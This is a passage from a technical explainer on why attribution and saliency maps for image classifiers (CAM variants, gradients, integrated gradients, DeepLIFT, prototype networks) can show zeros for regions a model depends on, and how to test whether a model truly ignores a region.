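Each cell summarises its whole receptive field, which is much larger than the patch of image beneath it. A zero cell can therefore cover pixels that the network uses, and a bright cell can get its value from pixels elsewhere. The general error is to treat a cell as if it described only the patch beneath it.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested how much cells depend on pixels outside their own patches. For one cell at a time, they changed the image in 500 small steps, following the gradient, to push the cell's activations towards zero. The pixels that changed most indicate what the cell depends on. In a ResNet-101 with a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, some cells depended mainly on a small part of a bear, such as its ear, while others depended on much of its body and the background.

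In face recognition networks, cells could also depend on parts of the image away from their own patches. The top row of cells in a shallower network depended on areas close to their own patches, but in two deeper networks it depended on the centre of the face. In such a network, a reader could wrongly conclude from a zero in the top row that the model did not use the forehead, when the cell depended mostly on the nose. The published evidence consists of pictures for one photograph and one face, so it shows that such shifts happen but not how common they are.

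A better upsampling method doesn't necessarily solve this. *JAFAR* (2025) describes an attention-based upsampling module and notes that feature maps from vision encoders are often spatially misaligned. The module lets each pixel draw on cells from a wider area, and in practice the pixel draws mostly on cells with related content. This can improve the upsampled features, but a pixel may be related to a cell's content without affecting the cell.

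### The same error in prototype-based classifiers

Some classifiers explain their predictions by comparing parts of an image with stored examples called prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. ProtoPNet, which most of these classifiers build on, compares each prototype with every cell and keeps the highest similarity score. To show where the match is, it stretches the grid of scores over the image and draws a box around the highest values.

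Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that such a box can be badly misleading. The box surrounds the top 5% of values, but in most of the networks researchers had used for this purpose, each cell could depend on the entire image. Even in the network with the smallest receptive fields, a cell could depend on about 70% of the image on average.

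Carmichael and colleagues calculate each cell's exact receptive field and spread the cell's score over all of it, keeping the largest score where fields overlap. In the masked VGG16, this rule would allow colour down to row 170 and still keep the dead zone black. But the receptive fields overlap so much that the map would show little detail. They therefore also chose networks and layers with smaller receptive fields, though this lowered accuracy somewhat. On the CUB-200 bird photographs, a VGG13 version with receptive fields averaging 10% of the image was 75.3% accurate, compared with 79.8% for a VGG16 version with receptive fields averaging 53%.

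To compare the two ways of drawing maps, the researchers started with a random image and restored the real pixels one at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. They recorded how many pixels it took to recover the original similarity score.

| Network and layer | Pixels needed, receptive-field map | Pixels needed, upsampled map |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 32.0% | 55.5% |
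| VGG19, fourth pooling layer | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-18, second stage | 4.1% | 96.8% |
| ResNet-50, third stage | 72.8% | 97.8% |

The receptive-field map does better partly by construction, because it ranks the whole receptive field of the best-matching cell first, and once those pixels are restored, the score must return to at least its original value. The results for the upsampled maps are more informative. A figure of 99.9% suggests that some of the pixels the score needed were ranked almost last.

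In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the prototype with the strongest match to each test image and drew a box around the top 10% of values in its map. They then used an optimisation algorithm to weaken the match by changing only pixels outside the box, and measured the effect. If the match depended only on pixels inside the box, these changes could not weaken it.

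In a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-34, the changes weakened the match by 23.7% on average and lowered classification accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. The box also moved. On average, 24.0% of the area covered by the old and new boxes together lay in only one of them.

They then tried two changes to training. One ran each image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. The other covered random rectangles in the training images. Together, these changes reduced the weakening of the match from 23.7% to 1.7% and the movement of the box from 24.0% to 8.5%, while accuracy on unmodified images stayed about the same. Covering rectangles alone reduced the weakening to 5.0%, raised accuracy to 78.6%, and avoided the second run, which makes training about 40% slower. The changes helped another model,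 ProtoPool, much less, reducing the weakening only from 11.2% to 8.4%.

This remedy makes the network depend less on pixels outside the box but leaves the connections in place. A low score doesn't prove that those pixels are irrelevant, because the algorithm may have missed a more damaging change. The map's values outside the box were low but not necessarily zero, so the benchmark measures the misalignment rather than false zeros specifically.

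### Moving the map closer to the pixels

Another remedy is to compute the map at an earlier layer, where cells are smaller and have smaller receptive fields. For the masked VGG16, we can trace the mask back to the last convolution of each block, then add the effect of interpolation, to find how far down the image a HiResCAM map computed there could show colour.

| Where the map is computed | Grid | Last pixel row that can have colour | Connected rows that are always zero |
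|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 | 14 × 14 | 88 | 82 (48%) |
| Block 4 | 28 × 28 | 132 | 38 (22%) |
| Block 3 | 56 × 56 | 154 | 16 (9%) |
| Block 2 | 112 × 112 | 165 | 5 (3%) |
| Block 1 | 224 × 224 | 168 | 2 (1%) |
| Pixels | 224 × 224 | 170 | 0 |

Moving back one block would more than halve the number of connected rows that are always black. However, activation maps from shallow layers contain noise that can make them inaccurate, according to *Region-CAM* (2025).

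The plain gradient at the pixels avoids the misalignment because it needs no upsampling. In its map, only the rows in the dead zone are zero on every image. But it is the noisiest option. Draelos and Carin attribute its "white noise" appearance to shattered gradients, which vary almost randomly between very similar inputs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds that late feature maps tend to carry more information about the class than the gradients of individual pixels.

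Late-layer maps also look better because they cover less of the network. Rao and colleagues point out that a method applied at the last convolutional layer explains only the part of the network after that layer, which is a much easier task. HiResCAM on the masked VGG16 leaves all thirteen convolutional layers unexplained, which carry information from row 170 up to the fifth row of cells.

Smoothing can make a pixel-level map easier to read. Zhang and Günther, whose method also produces class maps at the pixels, apply a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels. Such a blur can spread colour a short way into a dead zone, so the unblurred map is better for finding exact zeros.

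### Evidence against the class

CAM methods usually set negative values to zero so that the regions supporting a class stand out. Suppose a network has one dense layer, and one cell adds 3 to the score for "dog" while another subtracts 2. The score is 1, and the map shows values of 3 and 0. Removing the second cell would triple the score, but the map gives that cell the same value as one with no effect.

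The sign of a contribution can also be partly arbitrary. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that two networks can give identical probabilities but very different maps. For example, a cell with an activation of 2 and weights of 1 for "dog" and 0 for "wolf" contributes 2 to the "dog" score and nothing to the "wolf" score. Subtracting 3 from both weights changes the contributions to −4 and −6. These are still 2 apart, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the cell's value in the "dog" map drops from 2 to 0 after clipping.

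To solve this, Oh and Noh add a second classification head that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and they base the maps on this head. They evaluated the maps partly by average drop, which measures how much the class score falls when the map masks the image (lower is better). For the original CAM method on ResNet-50 with bird photographs, the new head reduced the average drop from 44.2% to 13.9%. On VGG16 with car photographs, the average drop increased from 31.5% to 43.6%.

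A more basic limitation of this solution is that its maps explain the new head, while the original head still makes the prediction. The method also discards negative weights, so evidence against a class still disappears. To see whether a region matters, it is simpler to skip the clipping and show positive and negative values in different colours.

### Multiplying by zero

Gradient times input is zero wherever the pixel value is zero. Suppose a pixel's value $x$ runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the class score is $s = 5 - 4x$. The derivative is −4, so for a black pixel the product is $-4 \times 0 = 0$, even though turning the pixel white would lower the score from 5 to 1.

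The zero in this example depends on how the software encodes brightness. If it stored darkness instead, as $u = 1 - x$, the score would be $s = 1 + 4u$ and the same black pixel would get a value of 4. Many image classifiers first subtract an average colour from every pixel, so the zeros fall on pixels of that colour instead of black ones.

HiResCAM has a similar weakness, since a cell with a gradient of 5 and an activation of 0 gets a value of 0. If a ReLU produced that activation from a negative input, a very small change to the image would not affect the score through that cell in that feature map. But the pixels beneath the cell may still affect the score through neighbouring cells.

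When two maps are multiplied, the result is zero wherever either map is zero. Guided Grad-CAM, for example, multiplies a pixel-level map by an upsampled Grad-CAM map, so a pixel with values of 0.9 and 0 ends up at 0. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) warns that a method that merges two maps to reduce noise can similarly lose regions the model relies on where either map is close to zero. In the masked VGG16, multiplying the pixel gradient by the HiResCAM map would make rows 89 to 170 black again.

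### Contributions that cancel

HiResCAM adds up a cell's contributions from all feature maps, and these can cancel even when the pixel underneath has a clear effect. Suppose a pixel $x$ feeds a cell with activations $A^1 = 3x$ and $A^2 = 2 + x$ in two feature maps, and the class score is $s = A^1 - A^2$. At $x = 1$ both activations are 3, so

$$\text{HiResCAM} = 1 \cdot 3 + (-1) \cdot 3 = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x} = 3 - 1 = 2.$$

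The cell contributes nothing to the score at $x = 1$, so the zero is correct as a measure of contribution. But raising the pixel from 1 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 2.

Contributions are unlikely to cancel exactly in a trained network, but they don't have to, because clipping sets any negative sum to zero. If the two contributions were 3 and −3.1, their sum of −0.1 would also become an exact zero in the finished map. Summing their absolute values would give 6.1 and show that the cell is active.

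### Counting false zeros

The dead-zone measure $\mu$ and the DiFull score detect none of these errors, because both penalise only colour in disconnected regions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mention the 61% as a problem with HiResCAM, but it doesn't affect their score for the method.

A simple addition would be to report the share of the seen region that a map sets to zero. If $S$ is the set of pixels in the seen region and $\Lambda(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, this false-zero share is

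$$Z(\Lambda) = \frac{\text{number of pixels } p \in S \text{ with } \Lambda(p) = 0}{\text{number of pixels in } S}.$$

For HiResCAM on the masked VGG16, $Z$ is at least 48% on every image, and clipping can increase it. In DiFull, $S$ would be the correct photograph.

The false-zero share is only useful alongside $\mu$ or the DiFull score. A map with the same positive value everywhere has a false-zero share of 0, although it is also positive in the dead zone. A map that is nonzero at only one connected pixel has a perfect $\mu$ but a false-zero share of almost 100%.

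The false-zero share may include some harmless zeros, because a connected pixel need not affect the score on a particular image. A stricter version would count only pixels whose gradient is nonzero on that image, since each of them does affect the score there. It would also make sense to count values too small to see when the map is displayed. Otherwise, a method could reduce its false-zero share to 0 by adding a tiny constant to the map at every connected pixel.

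## How can the gradient itself be zero where the model depends on a region?

Even the raw gradient at the pixels can be zero on a region that the model depends on. Paths still connect the region to the output, but for the given image their contributions to the gradient are zero or cancel out. Some operations also let a region influence the output without passing gradient back to it.

### Flat stretches and turning points

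Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, but moving $x$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. In this situation, called saturation, the input has already had its full effect, so small changes to it make no difference. The pointwise and local functional nulls both hold at $x = 2$, because no change smaller than 1 affects the output, but the global null fails.

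The derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$, but changing $x$ from 0 by 0.1 in either direction raises the output by 0.01. The derivative is zero only at that point, and the function is not constant on any neighbourhood of 0.

In practice, zeros are more likely to come from flat stretches than from turning points like the one in $x^2$. The class score of a standard ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its zero derivatives normally come from flat stretches. Networks with smooth activation functions can have turning points, but the pixel values would have to lie exactly at them. That is improbable over a whole region, unless the turning point is at a very common value such as 0 for black.

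### Inactive ReLUs

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a version of saturation with two inputs:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2).$$

Suppose $i_1$ is 1 if a network has found the front wheel of a car and 0 if not, and $i_2$ is the same for the back wheel. When both wheels are visible, the input to the ReLU is $-1$. Backpropagation sets the gradient to zero at a ReLU with a negative input, so both wheels get a gradient of zero. Removing one wheel leaves the output $y$ at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Covering the wheels one at a time would therefore miss their importance too.

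A single inactive ReLU is enough to make the gradient zero here because every path runs through it. In a large convolutional network, a pixel usually has many paths to the class score. The first layer of VGG16 has 64 filters of size $3 \times 3$, so a pixel away from the border feeds $64 \times 9 = 576$ units, each with many paths to the score. The pixel's gradient is zero only if every path is blocked or the contributions of the unblocked paths cancel. Large regions of exact zeros are thus more plausible in a gradient taken at a late layer, where fewer units lie between a cell and the class score.

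ReLU has no derivative at an input of exactly 0, and common software uses 0 in its place by convention. If a black pixel with $x = 0$ feeds $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)$, the software computes a gradient of 0, although raising $x$ to 0.1 raises the output by 0.3. This can happen across a black background if the filters have no bias, because each filter's weighted sum over black pixels is then exactly 0.

### Max pooling

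Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each block. If a block contains 5, 4, 3 and 1, the output is 5 and the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Raising the 4 to 4.5 leaves the output at 5, but raising it to 7 changes the output to 7.

The 4 also limits how much the 5 matters. If the 5 dropped to 0, the output would fall only to 4, a decrease of 1. Gradient times input would give the larger input a score of 5 and the smaller a score of 0. Shrikumar and colleagues leave open how best to assign importance through such maximum operations.

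A zero in one feature map is common, but a pixel that loses in all of them should be much rarer, because the winning position often differs between maps.

### Explaining a probability close to 1

The softmax function adds another flat stretch if the map explains a probability instead of a class score. Let $s_c$ be the score of the explained class and $p_c$ its probability. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial s_c} = p_c(1 - p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial s_k} = -p_c\,p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq c.$$

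Both approach zero as $p_c$ approaches 1. Suppose a network has only two classes, "dog" and "wolf", and the "dog" score is 20 higher than the "wolf" score. The probability of "wolf" is then about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the gradient of the "dog" probability is roughly that fraction of the gradient of the score.

In exact arithmetic the derivative is still not zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the probability of "dog" rounds to 1, so $p_c(1 - p_c)$ becomes exactly 0, while the derivative with respect to the "wolf" score remains a tiny nonzero number. A region that affects only the "dog" score therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero, even though it may affect that score strongly.

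Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when applied to the class score, but not when applied to the probability. Rescaling a map to a maximum of 1 normally undoes a uniform reduction in its values, but a map this faint probably stays dark because of rounding, or because the software adds a small constant to the maximum to avoid dividing by zero.

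Explaining the class score has a drawback of its own. In another of Cai's examples, an image contains a tiger cat and a boxer dog, and the class-score map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog. The probability map does not. Cai proves that, before clipping, it equals

$$E^{\text{prob}}_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(E_c - E_k),$$

where $E_c$ and $E_k$ are the class-score maps for the two classes. The subtraction reduces the values of regions that support a competing class. The same formula explains the axolotl: when all the other probabilities are close to 0, so is the whole sum.

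*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, but it suggests class scores for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. It mentions a third option, the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor $p_c$ from the formula. This helps when the class is very improbable, but not when it is very probable, because the factors $p_k$ remain. Cai therefore adds the class score to the logarithm, so the gradient of the class score remains when the gradient of the logarithm vanishes.

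### Cancelling paths

Contributions can also cancel on some images and not on others. Let a pixel with value $x$ feed two units, and let the class score be

$$s = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x).$$

At $x = 0.25$ both units are active and their paths contribute 8 and −8, so the derivative is zero. The score stays at 4 for every $x$ between 0 and 0.5. At $x = 0.75$ the second unit is inactive, the derivative is 8 and the score is 6. In a trained network, near-cancellation is more plausible than exact cancellation and would give a small gradient instead of zero.

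### Selection, rounding and detached branches

Some networks save computation by dropping image patches, or tokens, that seem unimportant. Suppose a network calculates two numbers from each patch, its relevance $r$ and the evidence $v$ it provides for a class. The network keeps patches with $r$ above 0.5 and adds up their evidence.

| Patch | Relevance $r$ | Evidence $v$ | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
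| A | 0.9 | 3 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 0.4 | −2 | No |

The class score is $3 + 1 = 4$. Patch C has a gradient of zero, even though the network dropped it because of its content. If its relevance rose to 0.6, the score would fall to 2. The gradient with respect to relevance is also zero for the patches that the network keeps. Lowering the relevance of patch A to 0.4 would reduce the score to 1, but a very small change would have no effect. The gradient for the kept patches therefore reflects their evidence but not their role in the selection.

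*LearnPrunerV2* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, uses such a threshold of 0.5 and excludes a dropped token from all later layers. Other methods keep a fixed number of tokens, choosing those with the highest relevance. *Shiva-DiT* (2026) does this in transformers that generate images, and notes that choosing a discrete subset is not differentiable. Whether a patch is kept then also depends on the relevance of the other patches. If the network in the example kept the top two patches, raising the relevance of C to 0.8 would replace B with C and lower the score from 4 to 1.

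Dropping a token doesn't always make the gradient zero at its patch's pixels. Wyatt, Clark and Voiculescu (2026) point out in *Reg4Pru* that removing a token cuts its gradient at the point of pruning. But earlier attention layers may already have mixed the patch's content into tokens that the network keeps, and those connections still carry gradient. Wyatt and colleagues also bring dropped tokens back later, because their network has to label every pixel of a medical image. The patch's pixels are sure to have a zero gradient only if the network drops the token before that token exchanges information with others, and never brings it back.

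Training a selection step requires some gradient, so developers often substitute an artificial one. *VisionSelector* (2025) gives a common formula, which it uses for a comparison method:

$$I = A_{\text{hard}} + A_{\text{soft}} - \mathrm{sg}(A_{\text{soft}}).$$

Here $A_{\text{hard}}$ is 1 for a kept token and 0 for a dropped one, and $A_{\text{soft}}$ is the token's continuous relevance. The stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ passes a value forward but treats it as a constant during backpropagation. For patch C, $I = 0 + 0.4 - 0.4 = 0$, so the network drops it. But the software computes the derivative of $I$ with respect to $A_{\text{soft}}$ as 1, and therefore the derivative of the class score with respect to the patch's relevance as −2.

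That number is wrong as a derivative, because raising the relevance slightly would not change the score. It is still informative, because keeping the patch would lower the score by 2. The same network can give the same patch a zero or nonzero gradient, depending on whether this training code is active when someone computes the map.

A stop-gradient operation can also create a false zero. If a branch computes $5x$ and the developer detaches it with $\mathrm{sg}(5x)$, raising $x$ by 0.1 still raises the output by 0.5, but the software returns a gradient of 0 instead of the function's true derivative, 5.

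The next table shows which functional nulls hold in these examples.

| Zero gradient | Pointwise null | Local null | Global null |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two visible wheels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Losing value in max pooling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Region that affects only the "dog" score, when the map explains a probability close to 1 | No | No | No |
| Cancelling paths at $x = 0.25$ | Yes | Yes | No |
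| Relevance of a patch, away from the threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detached branch | No | No | No |

In the two examples that meet no null, only the computed gradient is zero, so more precise arithmetic or a change to the code would reveal the dependence. Selection is harder to detect because the gradient with respect to relevance is zero at nearly every input. Raskutti and colleagues note that, under standard regularity conditions, a function is constant in a feature if its derivative with respect to that feature is zero throughout the relevant range. A hard threshold violates those conditions, as rounding does, so computing gradients on thousands of images would not reveal the dependence.

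### Blank maps for correctly classified digits

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish between the null that a method targets and the null that a score of zero identifies. They find that, for both saliency maps and integrated gradients, a feature that is irrelevant in the targeted sense always gets a score of zero, but a score of zero does not prove that the feature is irrelevant to the model.

They demonstrate the problem with a small pretrained ResNet on ten images of the digit 0 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They chose the five images to which the network gave the highest probability of being a 0 and the five to which it gave the lowest. On correctly classified digits, the saliency maps were close to zero everywhere. Gradient times input was also close to zero, because it uses the same gradient. Integrated gradients still produced a clear pattern, because the gradients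 were large at intermediate points between the baseline and the digit.

Raskutti and colleagues attribute the blank maps to saturation in the network's final layer. Softmax saturation seems the most likely form, because a final linear layer would not saturate by itself and they chose some of the images for their very high predicted probabilities. However, they do not say whether they explained a probability or a class score.

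The calculation may have turned small gradients into exact zeros. The researchers report a step size of 0.001 for the gradient-based methods, which suggests that they estimated each gradient from a small finite change. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability just below 1 can change only in steps of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. A slope below roughly $3 \times 10^{-5}$ would then produce no change. This would also explain why the maps stayed blank even after the researchers standardised each one to a variance of 1, which should make a uniformly faint map visible.

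Shrikumar and colleagues had earlier found little sign of saturation on the same dataset. They trained a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy and used different methods to choose which pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They erased up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image, and measured how far the network's output shifted towards the new digit. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was not common. The two experiments used different networks and images, and they may also have explained different outputs, because Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the layer before the softmax. Anyone who gets a blank map for a confident prediction should therefore first try explaining the class score from before the softmax.

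### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients address saturation by collecting gradients on the way from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturated example, let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by $2 - 0$ gives a score of 1, which is how much the output rose. In the example with two wheels and a baseline of 0 for both, each wheel gets a score of 0.5.

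The scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It guarantees a nonzero score whenever the image and the baseline differ in only one feature but have different outputs.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With ten equal steps in the saturated example, it evaluates the gradient at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. The gradient is 1 at the first four points and counts as 0 from $x = 1$ on, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 steps, the score is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they recommend checking the total against the known difference in output. Raskutti and colleagues used ten steps on MNIST, so their maps may be somewhat inaccurate in detail.

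Explaining a probability is less of a problem for integrated gradients than for the plain gradient, because the path also passes through images on which the network is uncertain. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that the factor $p_c(1 - p_c)$ can sometimes help, since it reduces the weight of gradients from the saturated part of the path.

### Comparing with a reference

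*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT, warned that gradient maps can mislead where the local gradient is zero. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input image and a reference image chosen by the user. For each ReLU, its Rescale rule divides the difference in output between the two runs by the difference in input. Backpropagation then uses this ratio, called a multiplier, in place of the ReLU's derivative.

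In the saturated example with a reference of 0:

1. The input $x$ rises from 0 to 2, a difference of 2.
2. The value entering the ReLU, $1 - x$, falls from 1 to −1, a difference of −2.
3. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a difference of −1, so its multiplier is $-1/-2 = 0.5$.
4. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the score of $x$ is $2 \times (-1) \times 0.5 \times (-1) = 1$.

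The result matches integrated gradients and needs only one backward pass. The disadvantage is that, like layer-wise relevance propagation, it can depend on how someone writes the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function for every input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

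At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

### Zeros that remain

Both methods multiply by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so any pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero. In the earlier example, where the class score is $5 - 4x$, the black pixel still gets 0 with a black baseline. With a white baseline it gets $(0 - 1) \times (-4) = 4$, the amount by which the black pixel raises the class score compared with a white one.

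The baseline for images is usually black, which matters on MNIST, where most of the background is black. The gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8, so a network may well rely on them. But with a black baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give these black pixels a score of zero, because they multiply by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Part of the clean appearance of such maps comes from this multiplication, so a blank background in the map does not show that the network ignores the background.

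Integrated gradients can also give a score of zero when the gradients along the path cancel, as Raskutti and colleagues point out. Consider $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 at $x = 2$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second. These average to 0, so the score is 0 even though the plain gradient at $x = 2$ is −1.

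Another false zero arises when the output depends on the smaller of two values. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, $x_1$ is the smaller value along the entire path. Integrated gradients therefore give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, although setting $x_2$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values would give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective. That is reasonable if the aim is to divide credit, but only the Shapley values show that the output depends on both inputs.

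DeepLIFT's Rescale rule has the same problem with $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore developed a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input 0.5. They tested it on a network trained on simulated DNA sequences. One of the network's tasks was to recognise whether a sequence contained both of two short patterns. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally gave one of the patterns a score of zero or less in sequences that contained both. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

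Integrated gradients misses any change in output that happens at a hard step. Suppose the class score is 10 times the rounded value of $x$, the baseline is 0 and the input is 0.9. The output rises from 0 to 10, but the gradient is zero everywhere on the path except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so $x$ gets an attribution of 0. Completeness does not apply because it requires a continuous function. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would give the correct total of 10 here, since it compares only the baseline and the input. Applying it to token selection is less simple, because the relevance of one patch can decide whether the network keeps another.

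## How can one check whether a model ignores a region?

Checking whether a model ignores a region requires evidence from the network itself, because an attribution score of zero does not settle the question. Tracing the network's connections can prove that the region is irrelevant on every image. If changing the region and running the network again gives a different output, the region is relevant. Formal bounds on the output can sometimes prove that a region is irrelevant even when it is connected to the output.

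A single quantity links these checks. Raskutti and colleagues measure a feature's global relevance by the largest change in output that it can cause. For a whole region $S$, the same definition reads

$$R_S = \sup_{x_{-S} = x'_{-S}} |f(x) - f(x')|,$$

where $f$ is the class score, and $x$ and $x'$ are any two images that agree everywhere outside $S$. The supremum (sup) is in effect the largest possible difference. The model ignores the region on every image exactly when $R_S = 0$. A missing path shows that $R_S$ is zero, a single replacement test gives a lower limit for it, and a formal bound gives an upper limit.

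### Tracing the connections

To find which pixels have no path to the output, one can set every nonzero weight to 1 and count paths, or use software such as Hill and Dalle's. For a network with a regular structure, such as the masked VGG16, one can also find them by hand. If a region consists only of such pixels, $R_S = 0$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation includes a rule that does the same job. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, use this "flat" rule to calculate receptive fields. They start with one unit and divide its relevance equally among all the units that feed it, then repeat this down to the pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives the formula

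$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1}\, R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the share that goes to unit $i$, and the denominator counts the units that feed $j$. Weights and activations play no part, so every share is positive and a pixel's total is zero only if it has no path.

The rule doesn't consider the values of the weights, so it counts even a weight of zero as a connection. In the earlier example with six pixels and four cells, the output uses cells 1 and 2, and a mask gives cells 3 and 4 a weight of zero, but the rule still counts cells 3 and 4 as connected.

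| Flat-rule score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | $x_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked connections deleted first | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked connections left in | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Only the first calculation finds the two dead pixels. The shares also become very small in deep networks. For a cell in VGG16's last convolutional layer, the relevance at the corner of its receptive field is about $10^{-15}$, which 16-bit arithmetic would round to zero.

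The tracing has to cover every step from the image file to the output. If the software subtracts each image's own average brightness before passing the image to the network, every pixel affects the values of all the others, so a region that the weights disconnect could still change the class score. Preprocessing can also remove connections. Many classifiers shrink a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keep only the central 224 by 224 pixels, which discards about 23% of the area of a square photograph.

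The absence of a path from a region to the output proves that the model ignores that region. If tracing finds a path, the region may still have no influence, so the next step is to run the network.

### Changing the region

The simplest test is to change the region, leave the rest of the image alone and compare the class scores. If even one such change alters a score, the model does not ignore the region. The change in score must be larger than the difference between two runs on the unchanged image, because some software adds numbers in a varying order, which can alter the last digits.

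Equal outputs are weaker evidence because the new content may resemble the old, as when a black square covers a black background, or the change may be too small to affect the computed output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) varied single input features of trained networks within a fixed percentage of each feature's range. When this percentage was very small, the output didn't change because of the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

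The choice of replacement matters even when the output changes, because a blanked patch can itself affect the network through its shape and location. Rao and colleagues therefore set weights instead of pixels to zero in DiFull. If a grey square changes the class score, the score still depends on those pixels, so the model does not ignore the region. The change does not show whether the original content mattered.

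Suppose the score for "dog" is 10, and it drops to 7 when a grey square covers the lower left corner. The corner may have contained evidence for a dog, or the edges of the square may act as evidence against one. If filling the corner with content from three other photographs in turn gives scores of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1, the grey square itself is the more likely cause of the drop.

No type of replacement is neutral. Blurring preserves colours and coarse shapes. Noise adds fine texture that photographs rarely contain. Content from another image looks natural but introduces new evidence and may leave a visible seam. An image-completion network avoids the seam, but it may reconstruct the very object that the test was supposed to remove.

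Phang, Park and Geras (2020) compared several of these options in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. They trained a second network to produce masks for a classifier's images, and measured how often a box drawn from the mask failed to locate the object. With a fixed ResNet-50 as the classifier, the error was 36.1% when they left the hidden pixels at zero, 36.2% when they blurred them, and 39.4% and 39.6% when they filled them in with two image-completion networks. Realistic content did not help, at least for finding objects. These error rates aren't direct evidence about what the classifier used, because a classifier may also rely on the background.

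Phang and colleagues also warn that masks trained against a fixed classifier can exploit its weaknesses, much like adversarial perturbations, which are changes designed to make a network fail. This makes it harder to get a sensible picture of the important regions, but it helps when the goal is to show that a model does not ignore a region. An effective way to do so is to search for the content in the region that changes the score most, for example by following the gradient. If any content changes the score, the model does not ignore the region, however strange that content looks. This does not show that the region matters in ordinary photographs, which is better tested with content from other photographs. Content from other photographs also works where a selection step makes the gradient zero and a search by gradient cannot start.

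### How many equal outputs are enough?

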